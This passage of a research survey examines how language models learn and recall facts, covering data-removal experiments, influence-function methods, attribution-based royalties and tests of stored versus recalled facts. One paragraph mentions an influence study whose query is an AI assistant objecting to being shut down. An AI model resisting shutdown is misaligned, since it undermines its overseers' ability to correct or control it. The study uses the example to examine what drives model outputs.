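The models in these comparisons differ in design as well as training text. For a fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of eight collections or versions of collections. The model trained on Comma's text scored 29.5 on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 29.1. Three other collections, assembled mainly from openly licensed or public-domain text, gave scores between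 26.3 and 27.5. Scores therefore varied more among the openly licensed collections than between Comma's text and the unlicensed web, although all were close to the 25 that guessing would give.

Training on Comma's text led to a much lower score than training on FineWeb (39.9 against 48.2) on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. The team think this is because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. More training can outweigh these differences. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 77.0 on MMLU.

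### Removing one fact at a time

Removing a publisher's content from the training data leaves other people's accounts of the same facts in place. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the facts first and then removing the documents that mention them, whoever published them. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with two OLMo 2 models, whose developers have published the training text and many intermediate versions of the models.

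The team looked for facts, such as the capital of Greece, that a model began to get right at a particular point early in training and kept getting right afterwards. They went back to the version saved before that point and found every document in the next stretch of training text that mentioned both Greece and Athens. They replaced these with unrelated documents, nearly always of the same length, and trained the saved version on the altered text.

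When the team removed the documents that mentioned both names, less than 5% of the total, the model got fewer of the chosen facts right but still learned many of them. Its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. When the team removed every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the total, the model did no better on the chosen facts than it would have by giving the most common answer. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

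Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the team used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. Replacing those documents lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on selected MMLU questions from 84.8% to 46.8%. On two sets of science questions, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6% and from 78.0% to 65.3%. Moving relevant documents earlier in training raised accuracy. On one of the science sets, it rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on questions that the model would otherwise have learned later.

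Several things could explain what the model learned without the matching documents. It may have picked up part of a fact earlier in training, or combined documents that each gave half of it. The search may also have missed documents that worded the fact differently, and it returned many irrelevant ones. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 check samples of the matches, and it rated between 10% and 61% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and search method. The team did not establish how much each explanation contributes.

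They also found that training is not fully repeatable. The team had chosen only exam questions that the original model answered correctly. When they repeated the training on the same text in the same order, the new models got 10% to 22% of those questions wrong. The team attribute this to small variations that occur when many processors share the work. The model had only just learned the material behind these questions, so its answers were especially likely to change, but the result is a reason to distrust a difference of one or two points between single training runs.

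### Removing a fact from a whole stage of training

Nadkarni and colleagues changed only short stretches of early training. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed 500 chosen facts from a much longer stage of training. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in. They then tested it in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers for each question.

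| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

Removing random sentences did no harm, so the losses came from the missing facts and not from having less text. The Norwegian and Swiss comparisons lack this check. The model without Persian training scored 26.0%. Sentences that name both the subject and the answer accounted for about a third of the complete text's gain over that score, and all sentences that name the subject, with or without the answer, accounted for about 70%. Oji and colleagues think that the model could still learn facts from neighbouring sentences, for example when one names Albert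 Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton.

Some of the remaining knowledge came from English. When the Persian text had no sentences left about a subject, the model still correctly answered 41.5% of questions in Persian about internationally known subjects, counting only facts it knew in English. For subjects from Iran and the wider Persian-speaking world, it answered 25.0% correctly, no better than the model without Persian training. Half of those subjects appeared fewer than about 300 times in the English text, while the typical international subject appeared almost 200,000 times.

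The figure for Persian subjects rests on only about two dozen facts, because the model got so few of them right in English, but it fits the other evidence about rare facts. If one source disappears, a model can still learn about Einstein from others, but it has far fewer sources for a regional poet or, by the same reasoning, for a council vote that only one newspaper reported.

### What these comparisons could miss

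None of these teams trained a large model with and without one publisher's archive and then tested both versions on facts that only that publisher had reported. The closest test used questions about New York Times articles, but other outlets will have covered many of the same events.

A general benchmark is unlikely to detect the loss of facts that only one publisher provides. If a publisher is the only source for the answers to 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, a model that learned all ten from the publisher's archive would score only one percentage point higher than a model that could answer none of them without it. For a model that gets about 42% of the questions right, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, so the two models could get the same score.

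These results may also not hold for larger models, since the largest in these experiments had seven billion parameters. A larger model might learn rarer facts from the same archive, as Gu and colleagues' results suggest, but it might also learn more from scattered mentions elsewhere, which would make the archive less necessary. Training large models repeatedly would help to settle this, but even Mímir's 17 models took 270,000 hours of processor time, and the team trained each version only once.

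## Influence functions: which training passages a factual answer depends on

Retraining a model without a large body of text shows what the model loses, but repeating this for every article in an archive would be too expensive. Influence functions instead use a single trained model to score each training passage by how much an answer depends on it. The highest scores often go to passages that only mention one of the names involved, rather than to passages that state the fact.

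### From retraining to a formula

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model learned the sentence "The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires" (the query, z′). The direct way to test whether a training passage z contributed is to remove z, retrain the model from scratch and measure the change in its loss on the query. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. If the loss rises, the model assigns the sentence a lower probability without z, so z supported it.

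With n passages, the test takes n further training runs. The shortcut comes from 1970s statistics, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for language models. L(z) is the model's loss on passage z. Its gradient, ∇L(z), is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. In theory, training ends when the gradients of all the passages add up to zero, because then no small change to the weights can reduce the total loss.

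Without z, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the weights have to move until they do. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table that records how much each number in the gradient changes when each weight changes. In other words, it describes the curvature of the loss. The result is

shift in the weights ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. For a model with only one weight, this is ordinary division: if the curvature is 4 instead of 1, the weight moves a quarter as far. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every passage, so researchers drop it, which leaves the influence score

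I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The raised T means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A high positive score means that the passage raised the probability the model gives the query, and a negative score means that the passage lowered it.

### How a dateline can outscore the fact

In a hypothetical model with just two weights, the first affects how probable "Buenos Aires" is in any sentence, and the second affects it only after a phrase such as "the capital of Argentina". The query's gradient is (2, 1), and there are two training passages to compare. One states that Buenos Aires is the capital and has the gradient (1, 2). The other is the dateline of a news report, "Buenos Aires, October 23", which names the city without mentioning capitals and has the gradient (3, 0).

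If both weights have a curvature of 1, the inverse Hessian changes nothing and the scores are

- statement of the fact: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- dateline: 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6

The dateline scores higher. Now suppose that thousands of other sentences mention Buenos Aires and keep the first weight from moving much, giving it a curvature of 4. The first product in each sum must then be divided by 4, which gives the statement 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the dateline 1.5, so the statement now scores higher.

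So a high score for the dateline can have two causes. If the curvature is 1 for both weights, the model depends more on the dateline, and removing it would harm the answer more. If the true curvature of the first weight is 4 but the researcher has assumed 1, the ranking is wrong.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate it, and Sindlinger's team compared three ways of doing so.

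Gradient similarity, like the first calculation above, ignores curvature. TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimates curvature from the gradients. It gives less weight to directions in which many passages have large gradients, and to directions that all the test questions share because of their common wording. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its Hessian using two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the approximation error but needs another pass through the data.

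Even the gradients contain too many numbers to store in full, so researchers compress them. Chang and colleagues reduced each one to 65,536 numbers, and the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. They also rescaled every gradient to the same magnitude. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages tend to get the top scores just because their gradients are large.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

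The formula applies to a model that has reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop training before that point, and a large network has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

The standard fix is to use a better-behaved substitute for the Hessian and add a small constant to it, but this changes what the score estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the new score approximates what would happen if someone pushed the finished model towards one passage while keeping its weights and other predictions close to where they are. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, so it may be of little use for explaining how a model first learned a fact.

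The leave-one-out effect is itself unreliable when many passages state the same thing. If 40 newspapers print AFP's profit, removing one copy may make no difference. Each of the 40 would then score near zero, even though removing them all would erase the fact. Retraining is also partly random, as the repeated runs of OLMo 2 showed, so part of the effect of removing a single passage is noise.

### Word matching against influence scores

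Researchers first tested whether these methods find the source of a fact by comparing them with ordinary search. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) used BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the language model.

They fine-tuned Google's mT5 model on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, each method ranked a few hundred candidate sentences, including all those that entailed the fact. A method scored 100 if the highest-ranked entailing sentence came first, 50 if it came second, 33 if it came third, and so on. BM25 averaged 78. TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training, averaged 49 with gradients from fine-tuning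 and 62 with gradients from pretraining. Combining TracIn with a method that compares the model's internal representations raised the average to 68.

The result was different for invented facts. The team made up 5,000 entities with names such as "entity-3300", gave each several names to make word matching harder, and trained the model on 50,000 facts about them. TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 88. Of the sentences in TracIn's top ten, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% for BM25.

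Akyürek and colleagues attribute much of the difference to saturation. If a model has already learned a fact, or nearly learned it, its loss and gradient on a sentence stating that fact are small. The sentence can then get a low score even though similar sentences taught the model the fact. With invented facts, the model starts with no knowledge of them and could not have learned them from any other text in its training.

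Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a web collection of 160 billion tokens, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. They also measured influence directly, by training the finished model for one more step on each of the ten top-ranked passages and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

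| How the passages were ranked | Facts with an entailing passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

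Many of TrackStar's passages supported the answer indirectly. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. It could help a model associate the name with Ethiopia and correctly guess Addis Ababa, though it offers no evidence about Shumye. For a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as the top one for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which was an announcement for a podcast about comics.

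Partial matches of this kind were more common for rarer facts. For facts with 100 to 1,000 co-occurrences in C4, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that stated the fact. The team takes this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such passages.

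### Wording, order and model size

Grosse and colleagues found a similar change with model size when they applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects, such as the appointment of bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passage shared few words with the query and came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer faces separation from its crew.

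A passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. In the reverse order, its influence fell almost to zero. This fits the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues described. A sentence can therefore state a fact and still deserve a low influence score.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For each question, they then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. For the model with seven billion parameters, they found it for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions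 were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library at Yale opened), which probably explains its lower figure for those questions.

The answers to mathematical questions depended on documents that show how to do a calculation, such as computer code for finding the slope of a line. The same documents tended to be influential whatever numbers the question contained. Wikipedia and trivia pages were especially influential on the answers to factual questions, but a document's influence on one of these answers was mostly uncorrelated with its influence on another. A document that helps with one fact is usually little use for another, so a developer who wants a model to know many facts needs text that covers each of them.

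Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the models' training data, so an answer may be missing only because the best document was outside the sample. They still found answers more often than one would expect if models learned facts entirely from vague associations.

### A controlled test with openly licensed text

Finding an influential passage does not prove that the model needed it. Sindlinger's team therefore combined influence scores with retraining, in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind for pretraining. They trained one model on all the text and another on the same text minus the sentences that support certain facts. If only the first model knew a fact, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences, which a good influence method should rank highly.

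For the main factual test, they trained a 356-million-parameter model on 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Patent claims were the largest part of the sample. They trained a second model of the same design on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

The test consisted of 7,731 facts, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace. Each fact had three wordings and between 5 and 60 possible answers. A model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings. Guessing would achieve this for fewer than one in a thousand facts.

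The model trained on openly licensed text got 3.6% of the facts right. This reflects the text's coverage more than its quality, since for 77% of the facts, the two names never appeared in the same sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues then looked only at facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences, which left 601 facts for the openly licensed text and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

| | Openly licensed text | Wikipedia |
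|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 7,731 facts | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Facts with at least ten co-occurrences | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy on those facts | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removing supporting sentences | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts known only to the model trained on all the text | 52 | 261 |
| Facts known only to the model trained on the reduced text | 30 | 158 |

Even when at least ten training sentences named both the subject and the answer, both models failed on about four facts in five. Model size does not fully explain this, because OpenAI's original GPT-2 model of about the same size, trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of web pages, knew 39.6% of the same 601 facts. GPT-2 may have seen these facts more often, since its training text was not limited to openly licensed sources, but nobody counted how many times that text stated each fact.

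For every fact a model had learned, the team removed the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences, as "France" does. The removed sentences made up 0.6% of those in the openly licensed text and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively.

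These averages understate how many individual facts changed. The Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts, and the model trained after the removal got 261 of those (40%) wrong. Accuracy fell so little because the new model also got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong. The team attributes such gains to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, a model may stop offering it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some facts may also have changed by chance, because the team trained each model only once and gave the two models their text in different orders. A second model trained on the complete text would have shown how many of the 261 facts a model loses without any removal.

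### What the influential sentences contained

The researchers then ranked sentences by their influence on the facts that only the complete model knew. They searched five million sentences from each collection, plus every sentence that supported the fact. They subtracted each sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one to cancel out influences unrelated to the fact.

In the openly licensed text, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both the subject and the answer, compared with at most 26% in Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, closely followed by K-FAC, and gradient similarity did worst. BM25 did worse than the best influence method in this test, but it improved substantially without the subtraction. The right and wrong versions of a sentence differ only in the answer, so after the subtraction BM25 ranked sentences by the answer's name alone.

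The team looked more closely at the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten. Of these, 66% named only the subject or only the answer, and 19% named both. Some expressed the right kind of relationship but about something else, such as the capital of Germany for a question about the capital of France. Fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%, and most of them contained one of the right names.

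The researchers think rescaling gave these fragments an advantage. In the two-weight example, dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the dateline a score of 0.89 and the statement 0.80. If the statement also reports a trade agreement, its gradient has a third number for the extra words, say 4, where the query's gradient has 0. Its score then drops to 0.39, although it states the fact as clearly as before. A news report that puts a figure in a long sentence would score lower for the same reason.

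### Loose associations or unreliable scores?

These results may mean that models answer factual questions largely from loose associations. A model that often sees "Buenos Aires" in news about Argentina may rank it first among possible capitals without having learned that it is the capital. This would explain why passages with only one of the names are so influential, why rare facts have more of these passages, and why models still get some facts right when the supporting sentences are removed. It also agrees with the OLMo 2 experiment, in which models learned many facts from text that never mentioned both names together.

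In Chang's experiment, an extra training step on passages that did not state the fact often raised the probability of the answer more than a step on passages that did. This also seems to support this interpretation, but the test favours influence scores, because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on how well the gradients of the passage and the query match, which is close to what TrackStar measures. And because the step comes at the end of training, it shows which passages would change the finished model, and these may not be the passages that taught it the fact. By then, the model may already have learned all it can from sentences that state the fact.

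The other interpretation is that the scores are unreliable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has finished, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights does not always produce a matching change in behaviour. Small technical choices can also make a large difference. TRAK, an earlier method, scored 0.401 out of 1 when Chang's team gave it about 300 wrong candidates for each fact, and 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

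Still, the scores are far from random. If 100 sentences among five million name both the subject and the answer, a random pick of ten would include one of them about once in 5,000 attempts. K-FAC filled 19% of the top places with such sentences, so it must be detecting something relevant. The method also worked much better on some grammatical patterns. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced how a model learned to accept "There are few cars" but reject "There are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.

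Removing the influential passages and retraining is a better test. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (William Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the same test for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that indirect evidence can affect what a model learns. The check took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

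None of these studies did the same for facts learned in pretraining. To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to remove the influential sentences that name only Buenos Aires, retrain the model, and see whether it forgets Argentina's capital. Until someone does, it is most reasonable to assume that both interpretations are partly right. Small models probably rely on associations for many facts, but the scores are too noisy to identify the passages responsible. Chang's and Grosse's results improved with model size, which is a reason not to apply the 66% figure to a current chatbot, which may have thousands of times as many parameters as Sindlinger's model.

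### Paying rights holders by influence

Some researchers, companies and royalty-collecting organisations have proposed using such scores to pay authors and publishers. Each time a model produced an answer, a share of the fee would go to those whose works most influenced the answer. In principle, this would reward a publisher for being the source of a fact even when the answer does not name the publisher.

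The fact-tracing results suggest that the money would often go elsewhere. If a developer divided one euro equally among the ten most influential sentences for each answer, then on the Wikipedia figures, sentences with both names would receive an average of 19 cents in total and sentences with only one would receive 66. A newspaper that reported a fact first could earn less than an agency whose datelines mention the right city. If a model repeated a misprinted figure for AFP's profit, the payment would go to whoever published the misprint.

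Saturation creates another problem, because the better a model has learned a text, the smaller that text's gradient becomes. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer could exploit this without breaking the rules of a payment scheme. The researchers trained a small model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors had to be paid. At first, these authors received 72 cents of every dollar. Further training on their books cut their share to 65 cents under TRAK and 67 under LoGra, a related method. When the researchers also made the model partly unlearn the other five books, the share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 under LoGra.

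Keating and colleagues argue that the model kept the value of the book authors' work, since another language model could identify which book its writing resembled in 82% of cases, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages from those books fell from 68% to 48%, so the developer would have saved money but ended up with a worse model. Further training alone harmed the model less but also saved less money. The experiment used a small model and a single type of text, but it shows that payments can fall for reasons unrelated to how useful the authors' work was.

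People could also dispute the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Some training examples also rank near the top for almost any output, so their owners would be paid for answers that have no particular connection to their work. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) discusses such examples in the context of music royalties. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment, and Sindlinger and colleagues also warn of unfair compensation.

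An economic model of the music market in *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) suggests that royalties based on influence scores work best when the scores are precise, and that fixed fees work better when they are noisy. The paper finds current methods too noisy for audio. The evidence suggests they are also too noisy for facts in text, so a publisher that licenses its archive for training would do better to negotiate a fixed fee than a share based on influence scores.

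## Tests of finished models: facts that are stored but not recalled

If a chatbot gives the wrong figure for AFP's profit, its weights may lack the figure, or the figure may be stored there but not recalled. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, but they have different remedies. Storing a missing fact takes more text or a larger model, while recalling a stored one takes different training or more computation when the model answers.

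*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored at least 95% of a large set of Wikipedia facts. But unless they worked through the question before answering, Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably recall 26% of the set, and GPT-5 could not reliably recall 34%.

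### Two tests for the same fact

Commercial developers rarely release their models' weights or training text, so Calderon's team judged whether a model had stored a fact by its behaviour. They used passages from Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on. According to one passage, three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject of this fact because it comes before Paterson, the object, in the text.

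To test encoding, the team gave a model the passage up to "along with bassist" and let it continue. Because a chatbot may continue with something else that is true, they also tried ending the passage with a direct question about the bassist. They counted the fact as encoded if the model passed either version. To pass, it had to be right in more than half of eight attempts, not counting answers too vague to mark.

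To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered all four correctly. They asked these questions with and without thinking, the text that many models write before they answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out the missing words from other facts.

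The results sort every fact into one of five profiles. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller models whose weights Google has published.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
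| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The benchmark has 2,150 facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked details that a reader could not guess and that would not change over time, then wrote the questions. Several rounds of checks removed more than half of the 5,000 candidate facts. Some of these checks used Google Search to find questions with more than one valid answer. Thirteen models gave about 4.5 million answers in total. Gemini also marked the answers, and a second marker based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

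Even with thinking enabled, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11% of the facts and GPT-5 12%. In Gemini 3 Pro, these recall failures were about seven times as common as failures to store a fact.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the largest model had encoded far more facts, so there were more it could fail to recall. Among encoded facts, the share the model could recall with or without thinking rose from about 10% to 59%, so size seems to have helped both storage and recall.

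### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon's team used page views to compare rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

Multiplying the share of facts the model had encoded by the share of those it could recall gives the share it could state straight away, about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. The figure for rare facts would have risen only to 63% if the model had encoded them as often as popular ones, but to 80% if it had recalled them as well as popular ones.

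Kandpal's and Mallen's teams found that models had low accuracy on rare facts, and researchers have usually taken this to mean that the models never learned them. That may well have been true of the older models in those studies. Among the 13 models in Calderon's study, the recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in all but the three smallest. For the strongest models, a wrong answer about a rare Wikipedia fact is now more likely to be a failure of recall.

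The same team also questioned the usual explanation of the reversal curse, which is that a model that learns a fact in one direction never learns it in the other. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it knew 82.9% when the questions asked for the object and 74% when they were reversed to ask for the subject. When the team offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no longer harder. They were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four.

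A correct multiple-choice answer shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model that has learned only the original sentence can start from the band and check whether it leads to Paterson. This is a simpler explanation than the one Calderon and colleagues give, which is that models have learned the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer.

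GPT-5's nine-point gap is also far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found with planted facts, where recall in the opposite order failed completely. This is probably because other websites state many Wikipedia facts in both orders. A figure that appears in only one news report isn't restated elsewhere in the opposite order.

Rewording a question, however, made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Calderon's team kept the names in the questions and changed the wording around them, so this result is consistent with the finding by Nishida and colleagues that some answers change with the name in the question.

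### Does the test overstate what models have stored?

The definition of knowing a fact is stricter than the definition of encoding it. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently. It would count as having encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but as knowing 66% of them (0.9⁴), even though it did equally well on every test.

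Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller than this. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, even though those questions have the same answer as the encoding tests. Some of the gap between storage and recall is therefore real, but the 34% figure depends partly on the threshold the team chose.

Completing a passage may also be too easy a test of storage. The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on fixed biographies completed them almost perfectly, yet it had linked each person's employer to the surrounding details instead of to the person's name. It had still encoded those facts by Calderon's definition. It is partly a matter of definition whether such a model stored a fact and lost access to it or never learned it as a fact about that person, and the distinction makes no difference to a user who asks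 about the person.

Wikipedia is also a favourable case because many websites copy or translate it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that its facts are relatively prominent and that other collections may give different results. Even its least-viewed pages are probably better covered than a council vote reported by one newspaper. The planted-fact experiments suggest that a model trained on such a report only once may retain almost nothing of it. For an archive held by a single publisher, encoding failures could still be the main problem, as they are for the smallest Gemma models on Wikipedia.

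Before licensing a publisher's archive, a developer could test whether its model already knows the facts in it by giving the model a sample of the articles, each cut off just before a key figure. If the model supplied most of the figures, the archive would add few new facts, and the developer would do better to work on recall. If it supplied hardly any, training on the archive might be worth paying for, provided that the model saw each fact often enough to learn it. The team built their benchmark with an automated process that should work on other collections, and testing one leading model on the benchmark cost about $500.

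### Answers that a model never gives

A second line of research looks for stored facts inside the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers asked about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one and measured K, the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranked the right answer higher.

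One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so K was 3/8. A simple classifier that the team had trained to judge answers from the model's internal state ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

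Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best method that used only the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this surplus "hidden knowledge".

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The team then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. Developers cannot recover such facts by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

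Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, as the theory of hallucination also implies when it compares judging with writing. The classifier therefore shows only that the model's internal state contains information about which answer is correct, not that the model has the answer ready to state. The team tested only small models because the method needs so much computing. Calderon's team suggest that some hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that the model can recall only in the right context, such as the original passage.

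### Why thinking helps with simple facts

When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

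These questions have no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Thinking made the models trained for it more consistent, with right answers in more of the eight attempts. This improvement would not be explained if thinking simply produced more varied guesses, some of them right. The Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, became less consistent when prompted to think step by step.

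Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps recall by altering what Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before it answered. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered, but on the first set accuracy began to fall once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

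The second reason is that recalling related facts helps the model reach the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered at once, but got it right after listing the kings. The researchers then deleted the statement containing the answer from that list and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. The model still answered correctly, but it did not when given meaningless text of similar length. Over the whole test, lists of recalled facts helped more than meaningless text.

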